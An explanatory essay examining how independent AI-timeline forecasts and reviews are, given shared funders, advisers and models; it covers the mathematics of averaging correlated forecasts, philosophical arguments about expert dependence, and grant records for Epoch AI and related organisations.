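# How independent are AI timeline reviews produced by a few philanthropically funded organisations?

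## What are AI timeline syntheses, and who produces them?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a major milestone, usually expressed as a probability for each year. In most of this literature, the milestone is transformative AI (TAI). The term comes from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined TAI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. More concretely, he wrote that AI would probably qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology of that importance, or if it could do the work behind most of the world's jobs or wages at roughly human cost. Surveillance or weapons built on AI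 would also qualify if they caused a change on that scale.

Karnofsky meant the term to be looser than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can. AI might transform the world while lacking many human abilities, for instance by speeding up a few important sciences. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported that the idea had begun to gain traction among scholars.

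Some forecasters build a timeline model, which explicitly calculates dates from stated assumptions. Others give a judgment-based forecast, a date or set of probabilities with no explicit model behind it. People who give these forecasts have often read the models, so the two are not fully separate. A synthesis is a review that compares or combines several models and forecasts. The research organisation Epoch AI wrote one for readers who might find it daunting to keep track of the originals.

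### Two models that recur in the reviews

Ajeya Cotra built the bio anchors model at Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), she estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model and when somebody could afford that much. She weighed six hypotheses about the amount. Three start from the computing power of the human brain and differ in how long the model must work before feedback shows whether it is improving. The others start from the human genome, the computation a brain performs over a lifetime, and all the computation performed over the course of evolution. The estimates range from about 10^24 to 10^52 arithmetic operations. To estimate when this would be affordable, Cotra projected hardware prices, the efficiency of algorithms and developers' willingness to spend. The chance of TAI by a given year is then roughly the chance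 that the largest project could buy the required computation by that year. Her median forecast was 2052.

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, set aside nearly everything about how AI works. He imagined somebody who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and who has since learned only how much effort went into AI research and that nobody has built AGI. Each year without AGI counts as a failed trial. In the simplest version, if the chance of success in the first year was 1/X, then after n failed years the chance of success within the next m years is m / (X − 1 + n + m). Laplace's rule of succession sets X at 2, so 65 failed years leave a chance of about 20% for the 16 years to the end of 2036. Davidson thought an even chance in the first year was implausibly high. With 1/300 instead, the answer falls to 4%. Counting researchers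 or computation as trials raises the figure, because both grow quickly, and his central estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% for 2036.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky called bio anchors the forecast he found most informative. In February 2026, Scott Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that its timeline, centred on the 2050s, no longer seemed plausible and that people were now discussing dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He attributed most of the error to one parameter, the speed at which algorithms improve.

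### The main syntheses

Open Philanthropy wrote the earliest of these reviews for its own use, while deciding how much weight to give AI as a cause. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015, last revised July 2016), Luke Muehlhauser reviewed expert surveys and trends in computer hardware and concluded that people knew "very little". He did no literature search. He had followed what he called a small field since 2011 and felt he already knew where most of the best work was. Much of it came from one group, AI Impacts, which had built on earlier work by two institutes and a few individual futurists.

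In a May 2016 post, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He gave little weight to the surveys, because he thought most respondents had answered without much thought. He relied more on long conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all close friends. He acknowledged that they were not a representative sample, and he did not expect the post to convince outsiders.

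More research was available by 2021, when Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* drew on a survey of AI researchers, bio anchors, Davidson's priors and several studies of economic growth and past forecasts. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, disclosed that it had produced many of these reports. In January 2023, Epoch AI published a review in which its staff combined five models and, separately, five judgment-based forecasts, weighting each by how much they trusted it. The median date for TAI was 2089 in the combined models and 2045 in the combined judgment-based forecasts.

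In 2024 Convergence Analysis, an AI-risk scenario planning group, surveyed a wider range of sources and found growing support for shorter timelines. Benjamin Todd's *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?* (2025), written for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compared timelines from company leaders, AI researchers and three sets of forecasters. The current version, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, includes figures from February 2026, when forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033.

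| Date | Author | Organisation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | Muehlhauser | Open Philanthropy | Very little is known; his own 70% interval was about 10 to 120 years |
| 2016 | Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy | At least a 10% chance of TAI by 2036 |
| 2021 | Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy (on his own blog) | Over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060, about two thirds by 2100 |
| 2023 | Epoch AI staff | Epoch AI | Median of 2089 from models, 2045 from judgments |
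| 2024 | AI Clarity team | Convergence Analysis | Most recent median forecasts fall 10 to 40 years ahead |
| 2025 | Todd | 80,000 Hours | AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion; no forecast is especially reliable |

These conclusions do not all concern the same event. Davidson forecast AGI, for example, while the forecasting team Samotsvety forecast a machine that could pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell the machine from a human. The wording of a question can also change the forecast a great deal. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that AI would do every task better or more cheaply than humans by 2047, but only a 20% chance that it could automate all occupations by 2079. Todd found the gap hard to explain, since occupations are bundles of tasks.

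### The organisations

Open Philanthropy grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and became the largest philanthropic funder of work on AI risk. Alexander guessed in 2022, in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, that it held most of the money in the field. Two institutes were working in the field before it. The Future of Humanity Institute, at the University of Oxford until it closed in 2024, studied threats to humanity's long-term future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in California, works on the dangers of AI smarter than people and compiled a dataset of old AI predictions. Both were small, with budgets of about $1 million a year each, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

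AI Impacts collects evidence about the future of AI and is best known for its surveys of AI researchers. Answers to its first, the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, varied widely, although more than half of respondents thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher. Epoch AI gathers data on the computing power, algorithms and money that go into AI. METR tests AI agents and measures how long the tasks they can complete would take a person, which gives forecasters a trend to extend. Forethought studies how society might manage a very rapid advance in AI.

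Metaculus is a website that aggregates its users' forecasts on many topics. Samotsvety's members earned their places through strong results on Metaculus and in forecasting contests. Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's leaders, also worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress published by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the arrival and effects of advanced AI.

Many of these bodies share funders or staff, or collaborate closely, so they form a network, though not necessarily a coordinated one. The network is small partly because the subject has no established profession. Karnofsky observed in 2021 that the question of AI timelines draws on AI, neuroscience, economics, history and probability, and that no job or credential makes anyone an expert on it. He also thought people shouldn't rely only on AI researchers, because building a technology is different from forecasting it.

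### Four kinds of dependence

Critics hold that a small group with one main funder, overlapping advisers and a few shared models has mistaken repetition of its own views for independent agreement. Defenders reply that people within the group disagreed by decades, sought criticism from outside academics, and forecast AI progress better than many outsiders did.

Karnofsky agreed in 2021 that the discussion was "too small, homogeneous and insular", but he did not accept that anyone should wait for a mature field before acting. Open Philanthropy stated in October 2024 that it had no institutional view on AI and that its staff and grantees often disagreed. Both positions could be right, because "independent" can mean several things. Epistemic independence is the kind that matters for evidence, and it means that one source's errors are unrelated to another's. Two sources can fall short of it by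 sharing money, people, inputs or judgment.

Two sources have shared funding when the same funder pays for both. Grants can affect which questions people study, who gets hired and which answers feel safe to publish, even though they don't directly change a report's numbers. These effects are hard to see in the finished report.

Two works share people when the same individuals write, advise on or review both. Amodei advised Karnofsky in 2016, and Cotra's report grew out of discussions with Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had earlier published forecasting work at AI Impacts. Davidson thanked Cotra, Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Katja Grace of AI Impacts for comments. Epoch AI's staff thanked Davidson for detailed feedback on their guide to his report, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*. Such comments usually catch mistakes, but reviewers are less likely to question an assumption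 they already hold.

Reviews share inputs when they use the same data, model or report. Karnofsky and Epoch AI both counted bio anchors and Davidson's priors among their evidence, so a flaw in either would affect both reviews. Muehlhauser noticed an older case, in which expert surveys and simple hardware projections gave similar dates. The projections had been famous for years and might have shaped the experts' answers, so he judged the two "not fully independent". *AI 2027* may be a more recent case. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* says that Daniel Kokotajlo, who led that project, allegedly based it on Cotra's model but replaced the anchors with his own estimate of the computation AGI needs. This account is second-hand. If it is true, the projects shared a framework but not the input that Cotra found hardest to estimate.

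Judgment is harder to trace because it leaves no citation. People may favour similar dates because they trust each other or because they started with the same instincts about technology. Karnofsky wrote that he and his colleagues had often relied on their impressions of what others who had thought a lot about the topic believed. When Muehlhauser seemed to change somebody's mind about one part of a forecast, the person rarely changed the overall date, and he suspected that the date had not come from the stated reasons. He acknowledged that the same might be true of his own forecasts.

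The four kinds do not always occur together. Cotra and Davidson had the same employer and many of the same colleagues, yet his approach gave only a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, while hers gave better than even odds of TAI long before then. The 2022 AI Impacts survey came from inside the network, but its answers came from 738 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, most of whom may have had no connection with the organisation. A Metaculus user who has never met Cotra or received a grant might still start from her report. Knowing whether two forecasts share a funder is therefore not enough to establish whether they share an error. The sections below discuss each kind in turn.

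## Why does it matter whether forecasts are independent of each other?

A review that combines several forecasts, as Epoch AI's did, is useful partly because mistakes cancel. Some forecasters date TAI too early and others too late, so the average is closer to the truth than most of the individual forecasts. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the forecasters share. In that case, ten forecasts may provide little more information than one, yet look just as convincing as ten independent forecasts.

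### What averaging gains

Suppose n forecasters each name a year for TAI. Every forecast misses the true year by some error. Assume that the errors are centred on zero and all have the same variance, v, which is the average squared error. Assume too that any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of r, which is 0 when one error gives no clue to the other and 1 when they are identical. The average of the n forecasts then has an error variance of

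v × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

This comes from adding the n individual variances, each equal to v, to the n(n − 1) covariances between forecasters, each equal to rv, and dividing by n². The result can be written as rv + (1 − r)v/n. When r is 0, this is v/n, so the average of ten forecasts has a tenth of the error variance of a single forecast. As n grows, (1 − r)v/n approaches zero, but rv does not change. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes such a term as a "constant price" for correlation.

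A set of dependent sources is therefore equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, as Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed. The psychologists Stephen Broomell and David Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give their formula for that smaller number, the effective number of forecasts:

n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

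Ten forecasts with a pairwise correlation of r = 0.5 are equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent forecasts, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. Adding more forecasts can never raise this number above 1/r, which is 2 here. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) also derives this limit for groups whose members respond to one another.

| Correlation of errors | 5 forecasts | 10 forecasts | 100 forecasts | Ceiling |
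|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which most people would find hard to notice, reduces a hundred forecasts to about nine.

Experts' forecasts often correlate far more strongly than that. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages it would sell in a year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These are correlations between the experts' judgments, not their errors, so they cannot be used directly in the formula. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of AI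 forecasting models. By the formula, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, although the paper's own estimate was 1.3.

Adding a less accurate forecaster can improve an average more than adding a more accurate one, if the less accurate forecaster's errors are unrelated to the group's. Suppose two forecasters each have an error variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Their average has an error variance of 0.90. Adding a third forecaster just like them lowers it to 0.87. Adding instead a forecaster with twice the error variance, but whose errors are uncorrelated with the others', lowers it to 0.62. Broomell and Budescu credit a 1978 paper by Hogarth with showing that a new expert who lowers the group's average correlation can be worth more than one with a better individual record. When forecasters fall into separate clusters, *Dealing with Expert Bias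 in Collective Decision-Making* recommends averaging within each cluster before combining the results, so that a large cluster does not dominate just because it has more members.

Nobody can yet calculate the effective number of AI timelines, because forecasters' errors, and the correlation between them, will be unknown until TAI arrives. For now, any value of r for the network is a judgment about how people reached their dates.

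### Bias that everyone shares

The formulas above assume errors centred on zero. Suppose instead that every forecaster makes the same mistake, b, in addition to an individual error. The average forecast is the truth, plus b, plus the average of the individual errors. Adding forecasters shrinks the last term but not b. For example, suppose ten forecasters share an error that makes their forecasts 15 years too late, and their individual errors typically add or subtract another 10 years. Averaging reduces the random error to about 3 years, but the average forecast will still be about 15 years too late.

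While the size of the shared bias b is unknown, it makes the forecasts' errors correlate, because it enters every forecast. The correlation r is the share of the total error variance that comes from b. If the shared and individual parts of the error have equal variance, r is 0.5, as in the example where ten forecasts are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones.

The spread of the forecasts reflects only their individual errors, not the 15-year error they share. Most of the ten dates above fall within a couple of decades of each other, so someone comparing them might conclude that the timing of TAI was fairly well understood.

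AI timeline forecasts could share a bias because they use a common input. For example, any forecast that took its rate of algorithmic progress from bio anchors would have inherited the error in that rate. Forecasts that borrowed nothing from each other could also share a bias, for instance if a funder mostly supported people who already shared its outlook.

### Agreement as evidence

Averaging works for forecasts of a date. For a yes-or-no claim, such as that TAI will arrive by 2040, the equivalent is to use Bayes' theorem. A reader multiplies the prior odds of the claim by a report's likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the report is as evidence. This ratio is the chance that the report's author would have endorsed the claim if it were true, divided by the chance if it were false.

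Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A report with a likelihood ratio of 3 triples the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. A second, independent report of the same strength triples them again to 9 to 4, or 69%. If the second report only repeats the first, the odds should stay at 3 to 4, and a reader who treats it as independent ends up at 69% when the evidence justifies 43%. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same two extremes for any number of experts, where independent experts each keep their full weight and perfectly redundant experts share the weight of one.

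Good forecasters will often agree because they are tracking the same truth. In *Belief Dependence* (2019), the philosopher Zach Barnett imagines two students who each answer five out of every six logic questions correctly. They will give the same answer at least two thirds of the time, even if they have never met. "Independent" here means conditionally independent: whether a claim is true or false, learning that one student accepted it doesn't change the chance that the other did. If the students are independent in this sense, their agreement is the strongest evidence that agreement can provide. For numerical forecasts, the equivalent requirement is that the errors are uncorrelated, however similar the forecasts are.

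Much of the debate about the timeline network is about why forecasts agree. If Open Philanthropy, Epoch AI and the users of Metaculus all arrived at similar dates, they might have copied each other, or they might all have read good evidence correctly. The dates would be similar either way, so telling which happened requires finding out how each forecaster reached them.

### Do followers add any weight?

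Philosophers disagree about how much a second expert's agreement adds when that expert has relied on the first. In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman imagined a guru whose followers adopt all of his opinions without question. He argued that nobody learns anything more from the followers' agreement, however many there are.

His proof uses the likelihood ratio. Suppose that experts X and Y both believe a hypothesis, H. The ratio for their joint belief is

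[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)].

The first fraction is the evidence from X alone. The second is the probability that Y joins X if H is true, divided by the probability that Y joins X if H is false. If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities are 1, so the fraction is 1 and has no effect. The fraction is also 1 if Y goes along with X 80% of the time whether or not H is true. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of X. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

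Y can meet this condition without relying on X, for example by running a separate experiment, or by checking X's reasons for flaws that X never considered. Goldman thought that outsiders could often presume some independence among scientists who criticise one another. But he also thought it extremely common for the same third expert to have influenced two people in one field, and he warned that outsiders would struggle to detect a bias shared by a whole discipline.

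David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, rejected Goldman's principle. Alves and Posselt's survey of the dispute, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, retells his example of a meteorologist whose forecasts other people simply accept. Those people may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging who can predict it. If so, their trust is evidence that the meteorologist is reliable, and a newcomer who learns of it should have more confidence in the forecasts. Coady objected that Goldman treated the probabilities as fixed, although they can change when a newcomer learns whom other people trust.

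Andrew Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, found this persuasive and discussed how it applies to climate science. Even if most climate scientists took their view of human-caused warming from a few colleagues, they would be well placed to know which colleagues to trust.

In 2013 Jennifer Lackey raised a different objection to the general rule against counting dependent opinions. She held that a person's agreement can add weight even when their belief rests entirely on a source's word, provided they depend on the source autonomously. This means that they assess its reliability, stay alert to contrary evidence and compare the claim with what they already believe. Someone who repeats the source uncritically adds nothing, but Lackey attributed this to their irrationality. Such a person is not the expert's equal, so the case cannot support the general rule.

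Barnett replied with a case in which everyone is rational. Millions of people determine the sex of chickens by a method that is right 90% of the time, and one person uses a different, equally reliable method. Nobody ever misapplies either method. When the millions judge a chicken to be male and the one person judges it female, an onlooker has no reason to side with the millions, because they have in effect all run a single test, even if they never met or copied each other. On Barnett's account, one belief depends completely on another when an onlooker who knows the second could have predicted the first with certainty.

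This account can accommodate much of what Coady and Lackey wanted. A follower's agreement is evidence about a source unless the onlooker already knows that the follower has vetted and approved that source. Agreement also adds evidence if the follower checks the answer itself. Suppose that Beth is right five times in six, and that Chad copies her answers but catches half of her mistakes and introduces none of his own. His agreement raises the chance that her answer is right from 83% to 91%. If he had worked independently and been as accurate as she is, it would have risen to 96%.

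Barnett's account suits AI timelines well because it does not require proof of copying. Two forecasters who put the same inputs into the same model will produce the same date even if neither has heard of the other. In another of his examples, Dawn asks three reliable friends for their answers and adopts the most popular one. She may be more reliable than any of them, but her answer adds no information for someone who already has theirs. Similarly, a review of forecasts may be the best single source for a newcomer, but a reader who has already counted those forecasts should not count their average as another one.

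Disagreement doesn't prove independence either. In another example, Chad copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six on a die, in which case he writes the opposite. They disagree one time in six, but his answers contain no information about the problem beyond hers. A forecaster who arbitrarily moved someone else's date by a few years would be doing much the same.

### Cascades and social influence

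Sensible people's judgments can come to depend on each other without anyone intending it. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch analysed one way this happens, which they called an information cascade. In a simple version, people judge a claim one after another. Each has a private clue that is right two times in three, and hears the earlier verdicts but not the clues behind them. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own clue.

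The first two people's verdicts therefore show what their clues were. If they agree, the third person should join them even with a contrary clue, because two clues outweigh one. The third verdict then adds no information, so the fourth person and everybody after that face the same choice and also join. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel and the third person is in the same position as the first. Two people in a row are both right four times in nine and both wrong one time in nine, so one sequence in five eventually settles on the wrong answer. Everybody has reasoned correctly, but a thousand verdicts may contain no more evidence than two agreeing clues. If all thousand people had followed only their own clues, the majority would almost never have been wrong.

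Coady used cascades to explain what he thought was right in Goldman's principle. Cascades depend on people seeing others' verdicts without the reasons for them, so forecasters who publish their calculations make a cascade less likely. Publishing calculations does not remove the social pressure to conform, however. *A normative theory of luck* notes that people may also abandon their private beliefs because they feel uncomfortable going against the crowd.

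Experiments on social influence have produced conflicting results. Lorenz and colleagues found in 2011 that social influence makes estimates converge without making them more accurate, according to the summary in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026). The danger is greatest when a crowd starts with a shared bias. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015) explains that people who learn each other's estimates tend to move towards the more common values. The group can then appear to agree on a figure far from the truth.

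More favourable evidence comes from an experiment reported in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (2016), in which people in groups of six guessed a proportion over three rounds of social interaction. On a scale of 0 to 100, the median individual error fell from 11.9 in the first round to 10.0 in the second and 9.8 in the third. This is compatible with the finding of Lorenz and colleagues, because individuals can improve by moving towards the group's average while the average itself stays where it was. A reviewer who averages the forecasts would gain nothing from that improvement.

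*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experimental datasets covering 2,885 people. It found that whether influence helps or harms a group depends on how the initial estimates are distributed, as well as on the structure of the network. A few influential voices therefore do not necessarily make a group less accurate. These experiments are only a loose guide to forecasting TAI, because guessing a proportion is a very different task from making forecasts about which people may exchange arguments for years.

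### Bubbles and echo chambers

Critics of timeline work sometimes call the network an echo chamber. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2020) used that term for groups whose members actively exclude and discredit relevant outside voices. He distinguished this from an epistemic bubble, in which people do not hear those voices, perhaps by accident. Nguyen argued that exposure to outside evidence can burst a bubble but may reinforce an echo chamber.

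Bubbles and echo chambers can both lead people to share errors, but an echo chamber is the more serious charge. To show that the network was an echo chamber, a critic would need evidence that its members taught each other to distrust outsiders. The insularity that Karnofsky complained of is closer to a bubble.

Some philosophers, including Lackey, have argued that neither structure is inherently bad. *The myth of the good epistemic bubble* (2022) disputes this.

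### What shared methods can gain

Complete independence has drawbacks. Ten forecasters who never read each other's work would all have to collect the same data on hardware prices, and each might make mistakes that a colleague could have caught. A shared method also makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement. Two people who both estimate the computation needed for TAI may discover that they differ mainly over the future price of chips, which they can then investigate. Two dates alone, such as 2040 and 2070, would not show them what to investigate. Alexander could identify the parameter most responsible for the error in bio anchors because Cotra had stated her assumptions separately.

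Collaboration may lower v, each forecaster's error variance, while raising r, the correlation between their errors. If ten forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.2, their average has an error variance of 0.28v. If working together raises the correlation to 0.5, the variance of the average becomes 0.55 times the new v. Collaboration then improves the average only if it cuts v roughly in half or more. For a reader who intends to rely on one report, only v matters, so any criticism that lowers it helps.

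Forecasters can keep some of the benefits of both independence and discussion by recording their own dates before they discuss them. A reviewer would then have both the original and corrected estimates, and could see how much the discussion had changed them.

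## Who paid for the timeline models and reviews, and who moved between them?

Grant records show who paid for much of the work on AI timelines, though nobody can yet measure how closely the errors in those timelines are related. Two funders appear repeatedly. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, is the largest backer of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises him and a few other donors.

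Some of the most widely used timeline models and reviews don't appear in grant records because Cotra, Davidson, Muehlhauser and Karnofsky produced them while on Open Philanthropy's staff.

Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and donors decide whether to pay for them. In an online discussion in late 2024, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker wrote that it advised more than 20 philanthropists besides Good Ventures, and that they turned down most of its recommendations. The grantmaker added that in the previous year it had helped to move tens of millions of dollars of their money to groups working on global catastrophic risks. A commenter replied that Good Ventures still supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, which the grantmaker denied. The commenter estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice. If so, other donors would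 have needed to give a little over $30 million to pass 5% of the total, and "tens of millions" could be more or less than that. The two also disagreed about how much credit Open Philanthropy deserved for other donors' grants.

### Epoch AI

Epoch AI's funding is the easiest to trace because it publishes the larger donations it receives. Epoch AI's *Funders*, which covers donations of $70,000 or more, lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and October 2026, the earlier ones under the funder's old name.

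| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
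| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

The nine grants total $47.8 million, about 96% of the listed donations with a stated amount. The October 2026 grant makes up nearly half of that total.

The first grant matters most for the history of the reviews. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* describes Epoch as a group that investigates trends in machine learning and forecasts the development of transformative AI. In its 2022 impact report, Epoch named this $1.96 million grant as the funding it had received. It then had 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time employees. In January 2023 it published its review of timelines, in which its staff ranked two Open Philanthropy models, bio anchors and Davidson's priors, first.

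Epoch was therefore judging work by employees of Open Philanthropy, its main funder. Open Philanthropy gave it $188,558 for worldview investigations the following month and $6.9 million in April, which was more than the $6.07 million over two years that Epoch had requested in its impact report. Repeat grants to a young organisation are ordinary, and the timing of these grants doesn't show whether money affected the ranking. But Epoch already depended on Open Philanthropy before it wrote the review, even though about 96% of the money it has received from that funder came afterwards.

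Listed donations from Epoch's other donors total about $2.2 million. In January 2025, Tallinn gave $600,000 and Likith Govindaiah gave $400,000. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave $200,000 to pilot a new test. Carl Shulman, an early AI risk researcher, gave $100,000 in 2023.

Epoch received a further $646,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026. According to the fund's records, $542,000 of this came from Moskovitz and $104,000 from Tallinn. Moskovitz's part and the grants from Coefficient Giving together make up nearly 97% of Epoch's listed donations.

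Epoch also earns money from contracts but does not publish their value. Its clients and partners have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic, the British government, the EU AI Office and the research arm of an investment firm. Epoch says most of its funding comes from grants and donations. When considering a new partner, Epoch asks whether it will keep full editorial control over what it publishes.

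### Grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Several other producers received large grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose published recommendations go back to 2019. The totals below combine its grants to each organisation. The organisations also raise money elsewhere, so these totals are not their full budgets. A matching pledge pays out only if the recipient raises money from other donors.

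| Organisation | Total through the fund | Years | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $4.35 million, plus up to $1.85 million in matching pledges | 2023–26 | Tallinn |
| AI Futures Project | $3.35 million, plus up to $0.5 million in matching pledges | 2024–26 | Tallinn |
| AI Impacts | $1.67 million | 2019–26 | Tallinn $1.10 million, Moskovitz $0.24 million, others $0.33 million |
| Metaculus | $0.75 million | 2025 | Tallinn |
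| 80,000 Hours | $0.71 million | 2019–24 | The fund's own account $0.44 million, Tallinn $0.24 million, Jed McCaleb $0.03 million |
| Convergence Analysis | $0.23 million | 2020–26 | Tallinn |
| Forethought | $0.10 million | 2025 | Tallinn |

METR's total includes $3.25 million that Tallinn gave in 2023 to the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which later became METR. The total for Convergence Analysis excludes grants it received on behalf of other projects, but includes $170,000 earmarked for AI Clarity, the project whose team wrote the 2024 review. The fund lists no grant to the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments.

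The AI Futures Project's grants were $505,000 in 2024, $1,535,000 plus a $500,000 matching pledge in 2025, and $1,305,000 in 2026, all from Tallinn. The 2025 award, at $2,035,000 including the pledge, was the largest the fund announced that year.

Tallinn does not choose these recipients alone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains how the fund divided $34.33 million. Twelve recommenders each estimated how useful additional money would be to every applicant, given how much the applicant already had, and revised their estimates as they talked to each other. Tallinn specified how much he valued giving each recommender more money to allocate. Software combined these judgments into proposed grants, which Tallinn could adjust.

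The recommenders worked in three groups, one with a general remit, one focused on fairness and one focused on freedom. Of the AI Futures Project's $2,035,000, the general group recommended $1,530,000, the freedom group $361,000 and the fairness group nothing. The remaining $144,000 came from a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's estimates. For Metaculus, the general group recommended $665,000, the freedom group $85,000 and the fairness group nothing. A grant from one donor can therefore reflect several people's judgments, although these recommenders discussed their estimates before finalising them.

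One funder's list may reveal little about how an organisation is funded. Forethought's $103,000 from Tallinn, for example, is small beside its baseline budget of $4.1 million for 2026. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for $3.9 million to expand and to extend the organisation's funding to June 2027. It reported that Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, another adviser to donors, had both evaluated Forethought and were recommending it to donors in their networks. A gift that follows such a recommendation may come from a donor with no visible link to either adviser. Tallinn has given Longview about $1.4 million through the fund since 2022.

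Between 2019 and 2021, the fund also recommended about $1.75 million for LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the debate over AI forecasts. Tallinn later made further grants to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum. Even people who have never received a research grant may therefore read the arguments on a site that the same donors helped fund.

### The wider field of AI risk

The best-known attempt to add up all this funding comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology and culture who criticises what she calls the AI doom movement. Fortune (2025) reported that she traced more than $1 billion for studying or reducing existential risk from AI to a small group of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She called Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor,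 and the organisation objected.

In October 2026, Weiss-Blatt estimated total funding for the field of AI risk at $2.879 billion, with about 71% (roughly $2.04 billion) from Coefficient Giving. The total depends on which groups are counted as part of the field. There are hundreds, including think tanks and campaigns for regulation, and few of them produce timelines. Coefficient Giving's $47.8 million for Epoch is about 2.3% of the $2.04 billion.

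The 71% is therefore a poor guide to how much any one forecaster depends on Coefficient Giving. Epoch's listed donations are much more concentrated than that, while the AI Futures Project's grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund came entirely from Tallinn. Weiss-Blatt's estimate supports the claim that one funder dominates the field, but it doesn't measure the share of timeline research that this funder paid for.

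### Who worked with whom

Dario Amodei advised the main funder on its early timelines work, helping to shape both Karnofsky's 2016 post and bio anchors. He later left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic, where he is chief executive. Moskovitz, the funder's main donor, was one of Anthropic's first investors.

Jacob Steinhardt, another of Karnofsky's three advisers, endorsed Epoch in its 2022 impact report, calling it underrated and praising its careful use of data. Neither man wrote Epoch's review, but Karnofsky's 2016 post, bio anchors and Epoch were each linked to at least one of them.

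Davidson has moved from Open Philanthropy to Forethought, where he has worked on AI-enabled coups. Forethought says in *Donate* that it hopes to build on the example of Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team, which no longer exists. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project endorsed Forethought there as "a spiritual successor" to that team and to the Future of Humanity Institute. He added that he would probably want to work at Forethought if he were not in his current job. Joe Carlsmith, a former senior adviser at Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, also endorsed Forethought.

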